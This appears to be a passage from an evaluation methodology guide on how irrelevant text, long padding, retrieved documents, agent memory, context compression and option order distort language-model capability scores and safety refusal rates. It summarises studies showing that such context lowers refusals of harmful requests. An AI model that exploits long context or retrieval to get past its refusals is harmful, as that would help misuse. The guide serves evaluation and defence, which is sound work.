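Most models' average scores barely changed. GPT-4.1's changed by 0.0, −0.9, −0.2 and −0.7 points on the four benchmarks. There were exceptions, and in one case the nonsense text raised a model's average by 8.5 points. The per-question measures for two of the benchmarks show much more change, even after the noise floor is subtracted.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: INS | MMLU-Pro: WTD | GPQA: INS | GPQA: WTD |
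|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 26.2% | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3% | 19.7% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8% | 15.9% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok-4.20-NR | 5.4% | 21.4% | 6.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4% | 47.3% | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7% | 15.3% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-fl | 5.9% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

GPT-4.1's average score on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its score on the worst tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. The drops on Humanity's Last Exam are mostly smaller, but this doesn't necessarily show robustness, because GPT-4.1 answers only about 4% of that exam correctly, and accuracy can't fall on a question that a model never gets right.

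Irrelevant text can change a model's answers even to trivial questions. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 computed 22/2 + 9 as 20 when the question stood alone, but as 19 when the nonsense passage came first. The passage also helped sometimes. When asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, the same model chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the passage and correctly chose E with it.

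Different models are fragile on different questions, so an evaluator has to measure the effect separately for each model and can't just drop one set of fragile questions from the test. The correlation between any two models' per-question changes was close to zero. Noise would weaken such a correlation, but it can't explain one this low. When the researchers split each model's trials into random halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average for MMLU-Pro. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

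Irrelevant text may distort the score on a dangerous-capability test more when the test has few tasks. Gains and losses tend to cancel over 500 questions, but they may not over a dozen difficult hacking exercises. Before sampling, Zhang and colleagues removed questions that might set off the providers' misuse filters, such as those on biosafety and cybersecurity, so their results apply to hazardous subjects only by analogy.

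### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The researchers also tried passages of random real tokens, ordinary web pages, and 20 earlier questions with their answers, and all of them caused instability. The earlier questions produced the highest INS on both benchmarks tested, perhaps because they look most like the task. Nonsense words gave the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so no type of text is reliably the most harmful. Questions affected by one type were somewhat more likely to be affected by another, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

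Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. Longer passages generally did more damage, although GPT-5.5's WTD stopped rising after 100 tokens while GPT-5.4's was still rising at 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, but the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08. A test with a short passage is therefore a poor guide to which answers will change in a long session.

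Reasoning before answering reduces the effect of irrelevant text. Instructing GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its WTD from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, where a model mostly either knows a fact or doesn't, WTD fell only from 11.8% to 7.6%. GPT-5.4 became much steadier when its reasoning effort rose from none to low, but going from medium to high did not reduce its WTD further. At high effort, its arithmetic errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes answered the wrong question or applied the wrong rule.

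Less encouragingly, instability tended to increase with training. The researchers could track this in Olmo 3, a family of open models, because its developers publish intermediate versions. Instability appeared during the first stage of training and grew as the model became more accurate. Later, fine-tuning on example answers changed accuracy only modestly but raised instability substantially, and training on human-style preferences then raised both. Google's Gemma-4-12B shows a similar pattern. After this later training, its average accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5% and its WTD from 24.5% to 40.7%. The choice of training data may also matter, since a version of Olmo trained on question-answer material was less stable than one trained on mathematics and code, but there were too few versions to establish this.

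### Length without distraction

Even nonsense words give the model something to process, so adding them can't isolate the effect of length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out every explanation other than length. They split each problem into its evidence and its question and put filler between the two. They also separately asked the model to recite both word for word, to check that it could still find them.

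When researchers used filler essays to stretch MMLU questions to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which lengthen the input without adding information. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell by 48%. Finally, they masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy on the same sums still fell, from 97% to 47% for Llama and from 66% to 32% for Mistral-7B.

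In the masked test, the evidence was thousands of positions away from the question, so distance might have caused the loss. Another version controlled for distance by putting the spaces first and the evidence right beside the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but the spaces in that version were not masked, so they might have caused the loss themselves. Because each test rules out the alternative that the other leaves open, together they are strong but not conclusive evidence that length itself lowers accuracy.

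Large losses from blank space alone seem to be mainly a problem of weaker models. Llama and Mistral were small models even by 2025 standards. GPT-4o added the numbers perfectly at every length and never lost more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on school arithmetic. These results fit the small average changes that Zhang and colleagues found a year later.

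One of the experiments also shows that a model can score poorly in a long context and still have the ability being tested. Mistral solved 70.6% of the arithmetic problems without irrelevant essays, but only 35.5% with about 26,000 tokens of them added. When it first copied out the relevant text and then solved the problem from that copy alone, it solved 66.7%. Evaluators who want to know what someone could get a model to do should try this method before concluding that the model lacks an ability, since a determined user might do the same.

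### Shorter reasoning

Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and irrelevant text can shorten it. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five such models 400 olympiad mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. In one condition, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, came before each problem. All five models reasoned less on both tests. On GPQA, the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%.

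Models can reason much less with little loss of accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning by 74%, the largest reduction in the experiment, when it solved one unrelated problem before each GPQA question, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. When a passage of Shakespeare came before the question instead, its accuracy stayed at 89.6%. Several other models lost 2 to 4 points on GPQA, which could be chance with so few questions. The researchers also ran 30 of the mathematics problems 50 times each under both conditions and found the losses mostly on the medium and hard ones. This is a problem for capability tests because hard tasks usually determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

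The models mainly skip checking their answers. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner with irrelevant text in front, but its reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. To test whether the text itself was responsible, the researchers took nearly finished chains of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue from there. With no added text, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so in 46%, and it used words such as "wait" and "but" less often. The model also rated its confidence in the same partial solutions higher when the Shakespeare text was present.

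Attempts to fix this had limited success. Prompting gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort made it write about 14% more, with or without Shakespeare, so its reasoning with the plays was still about half as long as without them. Gemma 4 31B scored 67.0% on the olympiad problems with the plays placed before them, compared with its normal 72.7%. Making it check its work again raised its score to 68.3% when the plays were kept and 71.8% when they were removed. Extra training on samples with irrelevant text restored the length of Olmo's reasoning but not all of its accuracy.

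The effect may not be limited to irrelevant text. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, two models shortened their reasoning just as much and lost about as many points as they had with Shakespeare. Nobody had checked whether the lemmas would help with the particular problems. Still, evaluators shouldn't expect the effect to go away if they replace an unrelated passage with one on the right subject.

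### One model, several answers

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger losses in average scores than the studies so far might suggest for good models. They tested seven models on 11 datasets with a random document, a random past conversation or a "hard negative", a misleading passage written to resemble the question. Average scores fell by 8% to 81%.

The upper end of that range depends heavily on the kind of average used. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The model with the 81% loss, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one customer-service task, which accounts for much of its overall loss. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. For random documents, the model's loss is 64% by the harmonic mean and 25% by the ordinary average. Losses of 45%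 and 25% are still large, and the stronger models also had substantial losses.

Two of the studies ran gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond and got almost the same score without added text, so their results are easy to compare.

| Text before the question | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 78.3% | 57.6% | Rodionov and colleagues |
| One earlier, unrelated problem and its answer | 78.3% | 72.5% | Rodionov and colleagues |
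| A random document | 78.2% | 75.3% | Lee and colleagues |
| A random past conversation | 78.2% | 65.9% | Lee and colleagues |
| A misleading passage resembling the question | 78.2% | 73.2% | Lee and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues' nonsense words had less effect on the same model and benchmark. The observed INS was 6.6% before correction, and an average can't move further than INS, so the average score changed by at most 6.6 points. An evaluator who tried only the random document or the nonsense words would have called this model robust on GPQA, while one who tried only Shakespeare would have called it fragile. Differences in reasoning settings and prompts may explain some of the spread, but a claim about whether irrelevant text affects a model is incomplete unless it specifies which text was used and how much.

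The studies also seem to disagree about reasoning. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy falls as models reason for longer in the presence of distractors, while Zhang and colleagues found that some reasoning makes answers steadier. The forced second check also raised Gemma's accuracy. Both findings could be right, because a misleading passage, unlike nonsense words, gives a model something plausible to reason about. Confused models may also reason for longer, in which case the longer reasoning would be more an effect of the confusion than its cause.

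### Whether robustness comes with mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust simply by getting better at a task. The researchers gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 versions that varied the wording, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the output and the noise in the prompt. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 versions. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. Robustness was between 81% and 94% on film reviews, where every model scored 95% to 97%, and far lower on graduate-level science. The researchers conclude that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis, since robustness will improve as models approach the maximum score on benchmarks.

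Accuracy and consistency are related partly by arithmetic, because a model that is right in every version is also consistent. The researchers compared their results with a model whose errors fall at random, which would be consistent on only 33% to 54% of the film reviews. But real errors cluster on difficult questions. A model that always misses the same 3 reviews in 100 scores 97% and easily beats that baseline, but this shows only that some reviews are harder than others.

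The study's results include exceptions. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had nearly the same accuracy on the BoolQ reading test, yet the larger was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. On FinQA, a test of financial tables that the researchers took from an earlier benchmark, the model with the lowest accuracy (4%) had the highest robustness score, presumably because it failed so consistently. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) also found differences between models on a single task, a four-step deduction mixed with irrelevant rules. Several models made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules, while deepseek-r1:14b's accuracy fell to 65% with 64.

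The noise in these experiments was also mild. The random text was a 70-character string at each end of the prompt, far shorter than 10,000 tokens of nonsense or 64,000 of Shakespeare. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that their variations had very small effects on accuracy, but they tested average effects, which can stay near zero when large changes on individual questions cancel out.

Irrelevant text probably affects models less, in general, on questions they have mastered. In Zhang and colleagues' data, adding nonsense tended to change a model's answers more on questions it had already answered inconsistently, though the correlation was only 0.21, about half the highest value that their noisy data could have shown. But Gemma became less stable during its later training even as its accuracy rose by 20 points, so accuracy gains in the middle of the scale don't guarantee robustness.

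For dangerous-capability tests, the middle of the scale matters most. When every new model scores 97%, evaluators can no longer use the test to identify which of them has just crossed a threshold. They can still use tests on which models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the saturation argument for not measuring the effect of irrelevant text is weakest for those tests.

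## Measuring the effect of added text on refusal and harmful-task scores

When irrelevant text lowers a model's score on science questions, the model has become worse at answering them. A drop in an agent's harm score after adding the same text is harder to interpret, because the agent may have refused more of the harmful tasks or may have attempted them and failed. Failed attempts offer little reassurance, since a later model may succeed at the same tasks.

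### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues looked for both effects in *When Refusals Fail* (December 2025), using tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated tools, so no real emails or posts go out. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including fraud and disinformation, and come in harmful and harmless versions. In the bakery example, the harmful version might ask the agent to find the bakery's page and post twenty fake reviews, and the harmless version might ask it to post a thank-you note there instead. Both versions require searching, drafting and posting, but only the harmful one gives the agent a reason to decline.

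The researchers placed up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task (150,000 for GPT-5, which couldn't handle more). They used four kinds of padding.

| Padding | Contents |
|---|---|
| Random | Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary list |
| Non-relevant | Passages of fiction in five genres, from humour to crime |
| Relevant | Encyclopedia articles and textbook passages related to the category of harm |
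| Multi-task | Other tasks, harmful and harmless, with an instruction to ignore them |

Only the random tokens are clearly irrelevant. Crime fiction might make a model more cautious, as with the murder chapter discussed earlier. The researchers chose the relevant articles to avoid giving hints but recognized that reading about fraud could itself increase refusals. The multi-task padding contains other harmful requests, and a model could reasonably become suspicious of a user who sends a long list of them.

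A rubric gave the agent credit for each step it completed, and a language model labelled refusals. Both methods ignored the padding, so a line like "I can't help with that" from a character in a novel could not be counted as a refusal.

By 100,000 tokens, scores on both harmful and harmless tasks had already fallen by more than half for the models that accept a million tokens or more. Refusal rates changed less predictably. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks had risen from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's had fallen. The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's drop as about 80% to about 10%, but the main text describes the rate as halving, which would leave it near 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% across all lengths.

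The discrepancy in Grok's figures affects how the models rank. Without padding, Grok refused far more often than GPT-4.1-nano. At 200,000 tokens, it refused less often than GPT-4.1-nano by the abstract's figures, but about as often by the main text's figure. It is safer to conclude that Grok's refusals fell and that it no longer refused far more often than GPT-4.1-nano, since both versions support this.

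The averages also don't show when a model refused. Sometimes the agent declined as soon as it read the task, and sometimes only after several tool calls. Long padding increased the share of late refusals, especially for Grok. An agent that finds the bakery's page, drafts the reviews and then declines to post them counts as refusing, even though it has already done much of the work. For GPT-4.1-nano, refusals of tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities started to rise at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than for other categories. The overall refusal rate at a given length therefore depends partly on which harms the benchmark includes.

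These results come from only four models, all more than a year old and none from Anthropic. The researchers used the easiest version of AgentHarm, which gives detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call, to separate the effect of padding from that of poor planning. That version also had the lowest refusal rates. On harder versions, performance might drop sharply at shorter context lengths. The researchers also reached three of the models through an intermediary service, so a provider's safety filter may have produced some of the refusals.

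Every model received the same random padding, so repeated runs averaged out the models' randomness but not the peculiarities of that text. The refusal grader differed between models because GPT-5 often offered a harmless alternative instead of declining outright. The cheaper grader missed this, so the researchers gave GPT-5 a stronger one with stricter instructions. Comparisons of one model at different context lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between GPT-5 and the other models.

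### Separating refusal from inability

A harm score combines willingness and ability. If every refused task scores zero, the average harm score is

H = (1 − r) × q

where r is the refusal rate and q is the average score on the tasks that the agent attempts. Suppose one agent refuses 70% of harmful tasks and averages 0.9 on the rest, while another refuses only 10% but averages 0.3. Both have a harm score of 0.27. If an engineer then improves the second agent's memory for long documents, so that it also averages 0.9 on what it attempts, its harm score triples to 0.81 without any change in its willingness to do harm.

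The harmless versions help distinguish these two agents, because an agent has no good reason to refuse them. If padding lowers the score on harmless tasks, the agent has probably lost some of its ability to do them. Estimating q directly from the harmful tasks that the agent attempted is less reliable, because padding changes which tasks those are, while the harmless tasks stay the same at every length. If an agent started refusing the most difficult harmful tasks, for example, the direct estimate of q would rise even if the agent's ability hadn't changed.

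GPT-4.1-nano's results allow a rough check. Its score on harmless tasks halved under long padding, which suggests that q also fell by half. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 5% to 40%, so the share it attempted fell from 95% to 60%, or to 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 of its former level. Together these changes predict

0.5 × 0.63 = 0.32

The harm score should therefore fall to about a third of its original value, which matches the roughly threefold drop the researchers observed. Refusals alone would have reduced the score only to 63% of the original, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from the agent becoming less able to complete the tasks.

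The calculation assumes that refused tasks score zero, but they can score above zero because AgentHarm's rubric credits steps the agent completed before refusing. Suppose the agent averaged 0.6 on attempted tasks before padding and 0.3 after, and each refused task scored 0.1. The harm score would fall from 0.575 to 0.22, which is 38% of its original value instead of 32%.

The check also assumes that refusals did not cause the drop on harmless tasks. If the agent had started to refuse a fifth of those tasks, its average on the harmless tasks it attempted would have fallen only to 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 of the original. Multiplying that by the change in harmful tasks attempted would predict a fall to 39%. This is a concern for Grok, which sometimes refused harmless tasks too. Finally, the check assumes that padding damages performance equally on harmful and harmless tasks. The check's close match with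 the observed drop is encouraging, but it could also result from errors in these assumptions canceling out.

With Grok, a low harm score could be especially misleading. If its refusal rate really fell from 80% to 10%, it went from attempting 20% of harmful tasks to attempting 90%, or 4.5 times as many. Its harm score would still fall if its average score on the tasks it attempted dropped by more than 78%, which is plausible because its performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. An evaluator who looked only at the harm score could then report that long contexts made the model safer, even though it refused far fewer harmful tasks.

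A missing refusal doesn't prove that the model was inclined to comply, since an agent that has lost track of the task may neither carry it out nor refuse it. Grok's low scores on harmless tasks are consistent with this, so the fall in refusals is stronger evidence that a safeguard stopped working than that the model was inclined to comply.

Rating scales for harm can hide refusals in a similar way. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports harmfulness ratings in which refusals fall into the lowest category. The Claude models in that study scored low partly because they refused so often. A model that answers carefully could receive the same average as one that refuses everything, although they would be very different to use.

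### Long documents about the same subject

While AgentHarm measures an agent's actions, *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model writes when an unsafe request comes with a long document. Paid workers collected web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote requests to go with them, producing 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words of context. Sixteen models answered each request with the document placed before it, placed after it, and left out.

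Every model had a lower *safety rate* (the share of cases with safe answers) with the documents than without them. The ranking also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from second to seventh among the eight open models. Evaluators who chose a model by its answers to short requests could therefore have picked one of the least safe for long documents.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the researchers used a stricter definition of safety for long inputs. A case counted as safe only if the model answered safely with the document in each of the two positions, whereas the short version needed one safe answer. Suppose the document has no effect and each answer has an 80% chance of being safe. If the two answers are independent, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases would pass, so the score would appear to drop by 16 points.

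Taking the square root of the long-input score removes this penalty if the two answers are independent and equally likely to be safe. In practice, a request that gets an unsafe answer in one position probably tends to get one in the other, so the true rate of safe answers should lie between the published score and its square root.

| Model | Safe without a document | Safe in both positions with a document | Square root of that score |
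|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 12.3% | 35.1% |

The stricter definition could explain most of Haiku's fall and much of Mistral's, but not Llama's, which is still close to 40 points after the correction.

The documents in the main experiment are relevant to the requests, so that experiment doesn't measure the effect of irrelevant text. To measure it, Lu and colleagues took 400 cases and gave four models either no context, random words, a document from another case or the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document, and the random words and mismatched documents had similar effects to each other. For the two Llama models, the kind of context made relatively little difference. The mismatched documents were irrelevant to the request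 but hardly neutral, because they came from other categories of unsafe request. For example, a question about fraud might have followed an article about self-harm.

In a test of context length, the Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew from 100 words to more than 8,000. The safety of GPT-4o and its smaller version fell sharply within the first 500 words and then barely changed. But the researchers always included the most relevant paragraphs first, so the longer contexts also contained a larger share of less relevant material. The GPT-4o results suggest that a few closely related paragraphs can reduce safety more than thousands of additional words do.

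*LongSafety* has no matching set of harmless requests. Its grader agreed with human labels 92% of the time, which is good for this kind of judgment. But the safety rate doesn't distinguish between safe answers that are principled refusals, careful discussions or failures to follow the request.

### Retrieved documents

Many products add retrieved documents to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models become safer when they answer from an encyclopedia instead of from memory. They used 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, the system retrieved the five paragraphs from English Wikipedia that best matched it.

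Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful information in Wikipedia explains only a small part of this. The researchers classified 94.7% of the retrieved sets as safe, and Llama gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions that came with those sets, compared with 31.5% of the rest. The two groups together give

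0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 9.2%

Removing every set that the researchers classified as unsafe would therefore have lowered the rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%. Some harmful paragraphs may have remained in the "safe" sets, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only when two automatic judges agreed, but such misses would have to be common to account for most of the increase. The researchers read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that models sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes or added knowledge of their own.

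The experiment changed the instructions as well as the context. Models given documents were also told to answer from them, and that instruction may itself have made them more willing to answer. An and colleagues suspect something similar, since models learn to refuse mostly in conversations without such instructions. The results are good evidence about the whole retrieval system, but they don't separate the effect of the paragraphs from that of the instruction.

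Gemma-7B seemed to resist the problem, giving unsafe answers to 3.4% of questions without documents and 2.2% with safe documents. But it correctly answered only 42.5% of 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, and it refused 22.2%. No other model scored below 63% or refused more than 5%. Gemma often wrongly treated the paragraphs as containing no answer. Its low rate of unsafe answers was therefore at least partly due to poor reading comprehension.

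### When "I don't have that information" looks like a refusal

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) built this distinction into its test. Five open models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents containing the answer, with documents on the same subject that didn't contain it, and with random documents on harmless subjects. Because the researchers supplied the documents themselves, a poor search engine could not make a model look safe. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the questioner wanted.

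| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Random documents make every model appear much safer, but the models often declined because the documents lacked the information rather than because the request was harmful. Phi-4 refused one violent question on safety grounds when it had no documents. When given random documents, it said that they were about gardening and did not mention the subject. A refusal rate would count both answers as successes, although the second gives no reason to expect a refusal when the relevant document is available. When given the relevant document, Phi-4 provided the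 requested answer to 41% of the questions.

The earlier study by An and colleagues provides a control for this result. They also gave models random documents with harmless questions and told them to answer only from the documents. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 0.3%, compared with 65.2% with the retrieved paragraphs. One would therefore expect a model that follows its instructions to give far fewer harmful answers with random documents, whether or not it recognizes harm.

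The documents on the same subject had mixed effects. Three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave slightly more unsafe answers, and Qwen gave clearly more. This pattern is weaker than the one An and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, questions and graders, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* reports only a single run. Harmless documents on a dangerous subject can make a model less safe, but this doesn't seem to happen with every model.

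The choice of grader also affects the measured rate of unsafe answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three automatic safety judges and counted an answer as unsafe when at least two agreed. On questions about fraud and scams, the judges flagged 14.8%, 0.2% and 16.2% of the answers. The 0.2% came from Google's ShieldGemma, which checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content but has no separate policy on fraud. An evaluator using only ShieldGemma would have found almost no unsafe answers about fraud, whichever documents came with the question.

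Other retrieval experiments also show that relevant material can lower safety. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models access to Wikipedia, and their refusal rates on two tests of harmful requests fell by 7 to 29 percentage points. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that even web pages that warned against a harmful activity raised eight models' harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. This is a relative increase in scores on a 1-to-5 scale, as in a rise from 2.0 to 2.5, not a 25-point fall in refusals. The effect was strongest when the page was closely related to the request.

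The two studies explain the effect differently. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues argue that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves, because better or deeper searches made little difference. But all their searches were for relevant material. The experiments that swapped in unrelated documents are better evidence on this point, and they showed that content did matter, at least for some models.

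### Memory from earlier tasks

Agents can also add their own context to a request, since some store notes from previous tasks and retrieve them weeks later. If such an agent's violations increase over time, its growing memory may not be the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues ran an email assistant on messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated over the months whether or not the assistant had memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

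To remove this confusion, the researchers saved copies of the memory after different numbers of tasks and gave each copy the same set of requests. They did not let the agent store those requests, because storing them would have changed the memory for the next test. The same model also answered every request without memory. The researchers counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent behaved unsafely with memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content could have come only from something the agent had retrieved.

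The researchers report that, on ordinary tasks with no attacker involved, agents with memory committed more violations than matched agents without it, and the rate tended to increase as the memory grew. Their strict definition makes a chance difference between the two runs less likely to count, but it doesn't subtract violations that memory prevents, such as when a stored note leads the agent to keep a patient's details private. The memory-induced rate therefore measures added failures, not the net effect on safety. The researchers also selected some of the requests because they had caused violations in a pilot, so the rates on those requests are poor estimates of how often such failures would happen in an ordinary office.

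### Compressing the context

Long contexts take a lot of compute to process, so some systems convert text into a shorter internal representation before the model processes it. This compression might also avoid the effects of length. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, measured refusals with and without compression on 156 harmful requests and 156 harmless ones.

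| Model and compression method | Harmful requests refused, uncompressed | Harmful requests refused, compressed | Harmless requests refused, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% | 0% |

Refusals of harmful requests fell in all four cases and on two established benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate, for example, fell from 84.0% to 47.5% on one benchmark and from 93.5% to 70.2% on the other. The compressors had learned to preserve the meaning of a text well enough to reconstruct it, so a developer who checked only for preserved meaning would have missed the drop in refusals.

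Refusals of the harmless requests stayed at or near zero, which rules out a general shift in how often the models refused. These requests are a weaker control than AgentHarm's harmless tasks, because counting refusals doesn't show whether compression also made the models less capable. The experiment therefore shows that the models refused harmful requests less often, but not that their useful help to someone with bad intentions increased by as much.

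Nguyen and Lin compressed the entire request, whereas most such systems compress a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text. In those systems, the model would still receive the question in the form on which it learned to refuse. All four models are small and old by late 2026, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. To find out, a company that compresses its agents' histories would have to run the same comparison on its own system, leaving the user's latest message uncompressed if its product does.

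## Testing for effects of order, position and answer format

Padding and retrieved documents add text to a prompt, but an evaluator can also change a score by rearranging the existing text, as ETS did when it repeated its 1984 questions in different positions. These effects are easy to test because every version of the prompt has the same content, so the right answer should stay the same.

An order test should move only material whose sequence carries no meaning. If an evaluator shuffles the emails in a thread, an instruction may end up after the message that cancelled it, and a sensible assistant would then act differently. Options such as "none of the above" must also stay in place.

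### What to move and what to keep still

| What moves | Procedure | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | Put the right answer in each position in turn | The wording, the labels from (A) to (D), the order of the wrong answers |
| Worked examples | Present the same examples sorted, reverse-sorted and shuffled | Which examples appear, and where the block of examples stands |
| Documents | Move the document that contains the answer from first place to the middle to last | The other documents and their order |
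| The task itself | Put the request before, after or between the other material | All the other material |

Hadeliya and colleagues varied the position of padding by putting it before or after an agent's task. An evaluator who moves two things at once, such as the answer options and the examples, can't tell which move changed the score.

The *spread* is the accuracy in the best position minus the accuracy in the worst. The *flip rate* is the share of items whose answer changes. Like instability (INS), the flip rate includes changes that cancel out in the average scores, so it can be high even when the spread is zero.

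Flips also determine how strongly a model appears to favour certain letters. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, points out that when every option appears equally often in every position, the overall preference is the flip rate multiplied by the preference among the questions that flip. A question that always gets the same answer adds nothing to the preference, because that answer has appeared equally often under each letter. If 20% of four-option questions flip, and on those the model picks (A) 55% of the time and (D) 15%, then (A) gets 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 55% = 31% of all answers and (D) gets 23%. This 8-point gap is 20% of the 40-point gap among the questions that flip.

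The flip rate has a noise floor too, which the evaluator can estimate by running one unchanged prompt twice.

### A Latin square for four options

Four answer options have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put each option in each position once. Such a set of orders is called a Latin square. Here is one for the question about which warning symbol means "flammable", where the right answer is the flame.

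| | (A) | (B) | (C) | (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Flame | Skull | Bomb | Cylinder |
| Order 2 | Cylinder | Flame | Skull | Bomb |
| Order 3 | Bomb | Cylinder | Flame | Skull |
| Order 4 | Skull | Bomb | Cylinder | Flame |

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 such questions and picks (A) whenever it doesn't know. It scores 100% when the right answer is always at (A) and 60% in each of the other three positions, so the spread is 40 points and the average is

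(100 + 60 + 60 + 60)/4 = 70%

A model that could answer the same 60 questions and guessed at random on the rest would also average 70%. Counterbalancing therefore removes the advantage of a preference that happens to match the answer key, but the score still includes correct guesses. To estimate how many questions the model can answer without guessing, the evaluator can count those it gets right in all four orders, which here is 60.

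A single fixed order can give two equally knowledgeable models different scores. Suppose 40% of a test's right answers are at (A) and 20% are at (D), and each model can answer 60% of the questions. A model that picks (A) on the rest would score about 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76%, while one that picks (D) would score about 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 68%. A single run is much less distorted when the right answers are spread evenly. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), an ordinary run with roughly balanced answer positions gave results very close to the average of four runs, one for each position of the right answer.

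The table above has a weakness. The skull comes straight after the flame in three of the four orders, so an effect of that pairing would not average out. Such effects probably matter more for worked examples and documents than for short options. A balanced Latin square solves this problem at no extra cost:

- flame, skull, cylinder, bomb
- skull, bomb, flame, cylinder
- bomb, cylinder, skull, flame
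- cylinder, flame, bomb, skull

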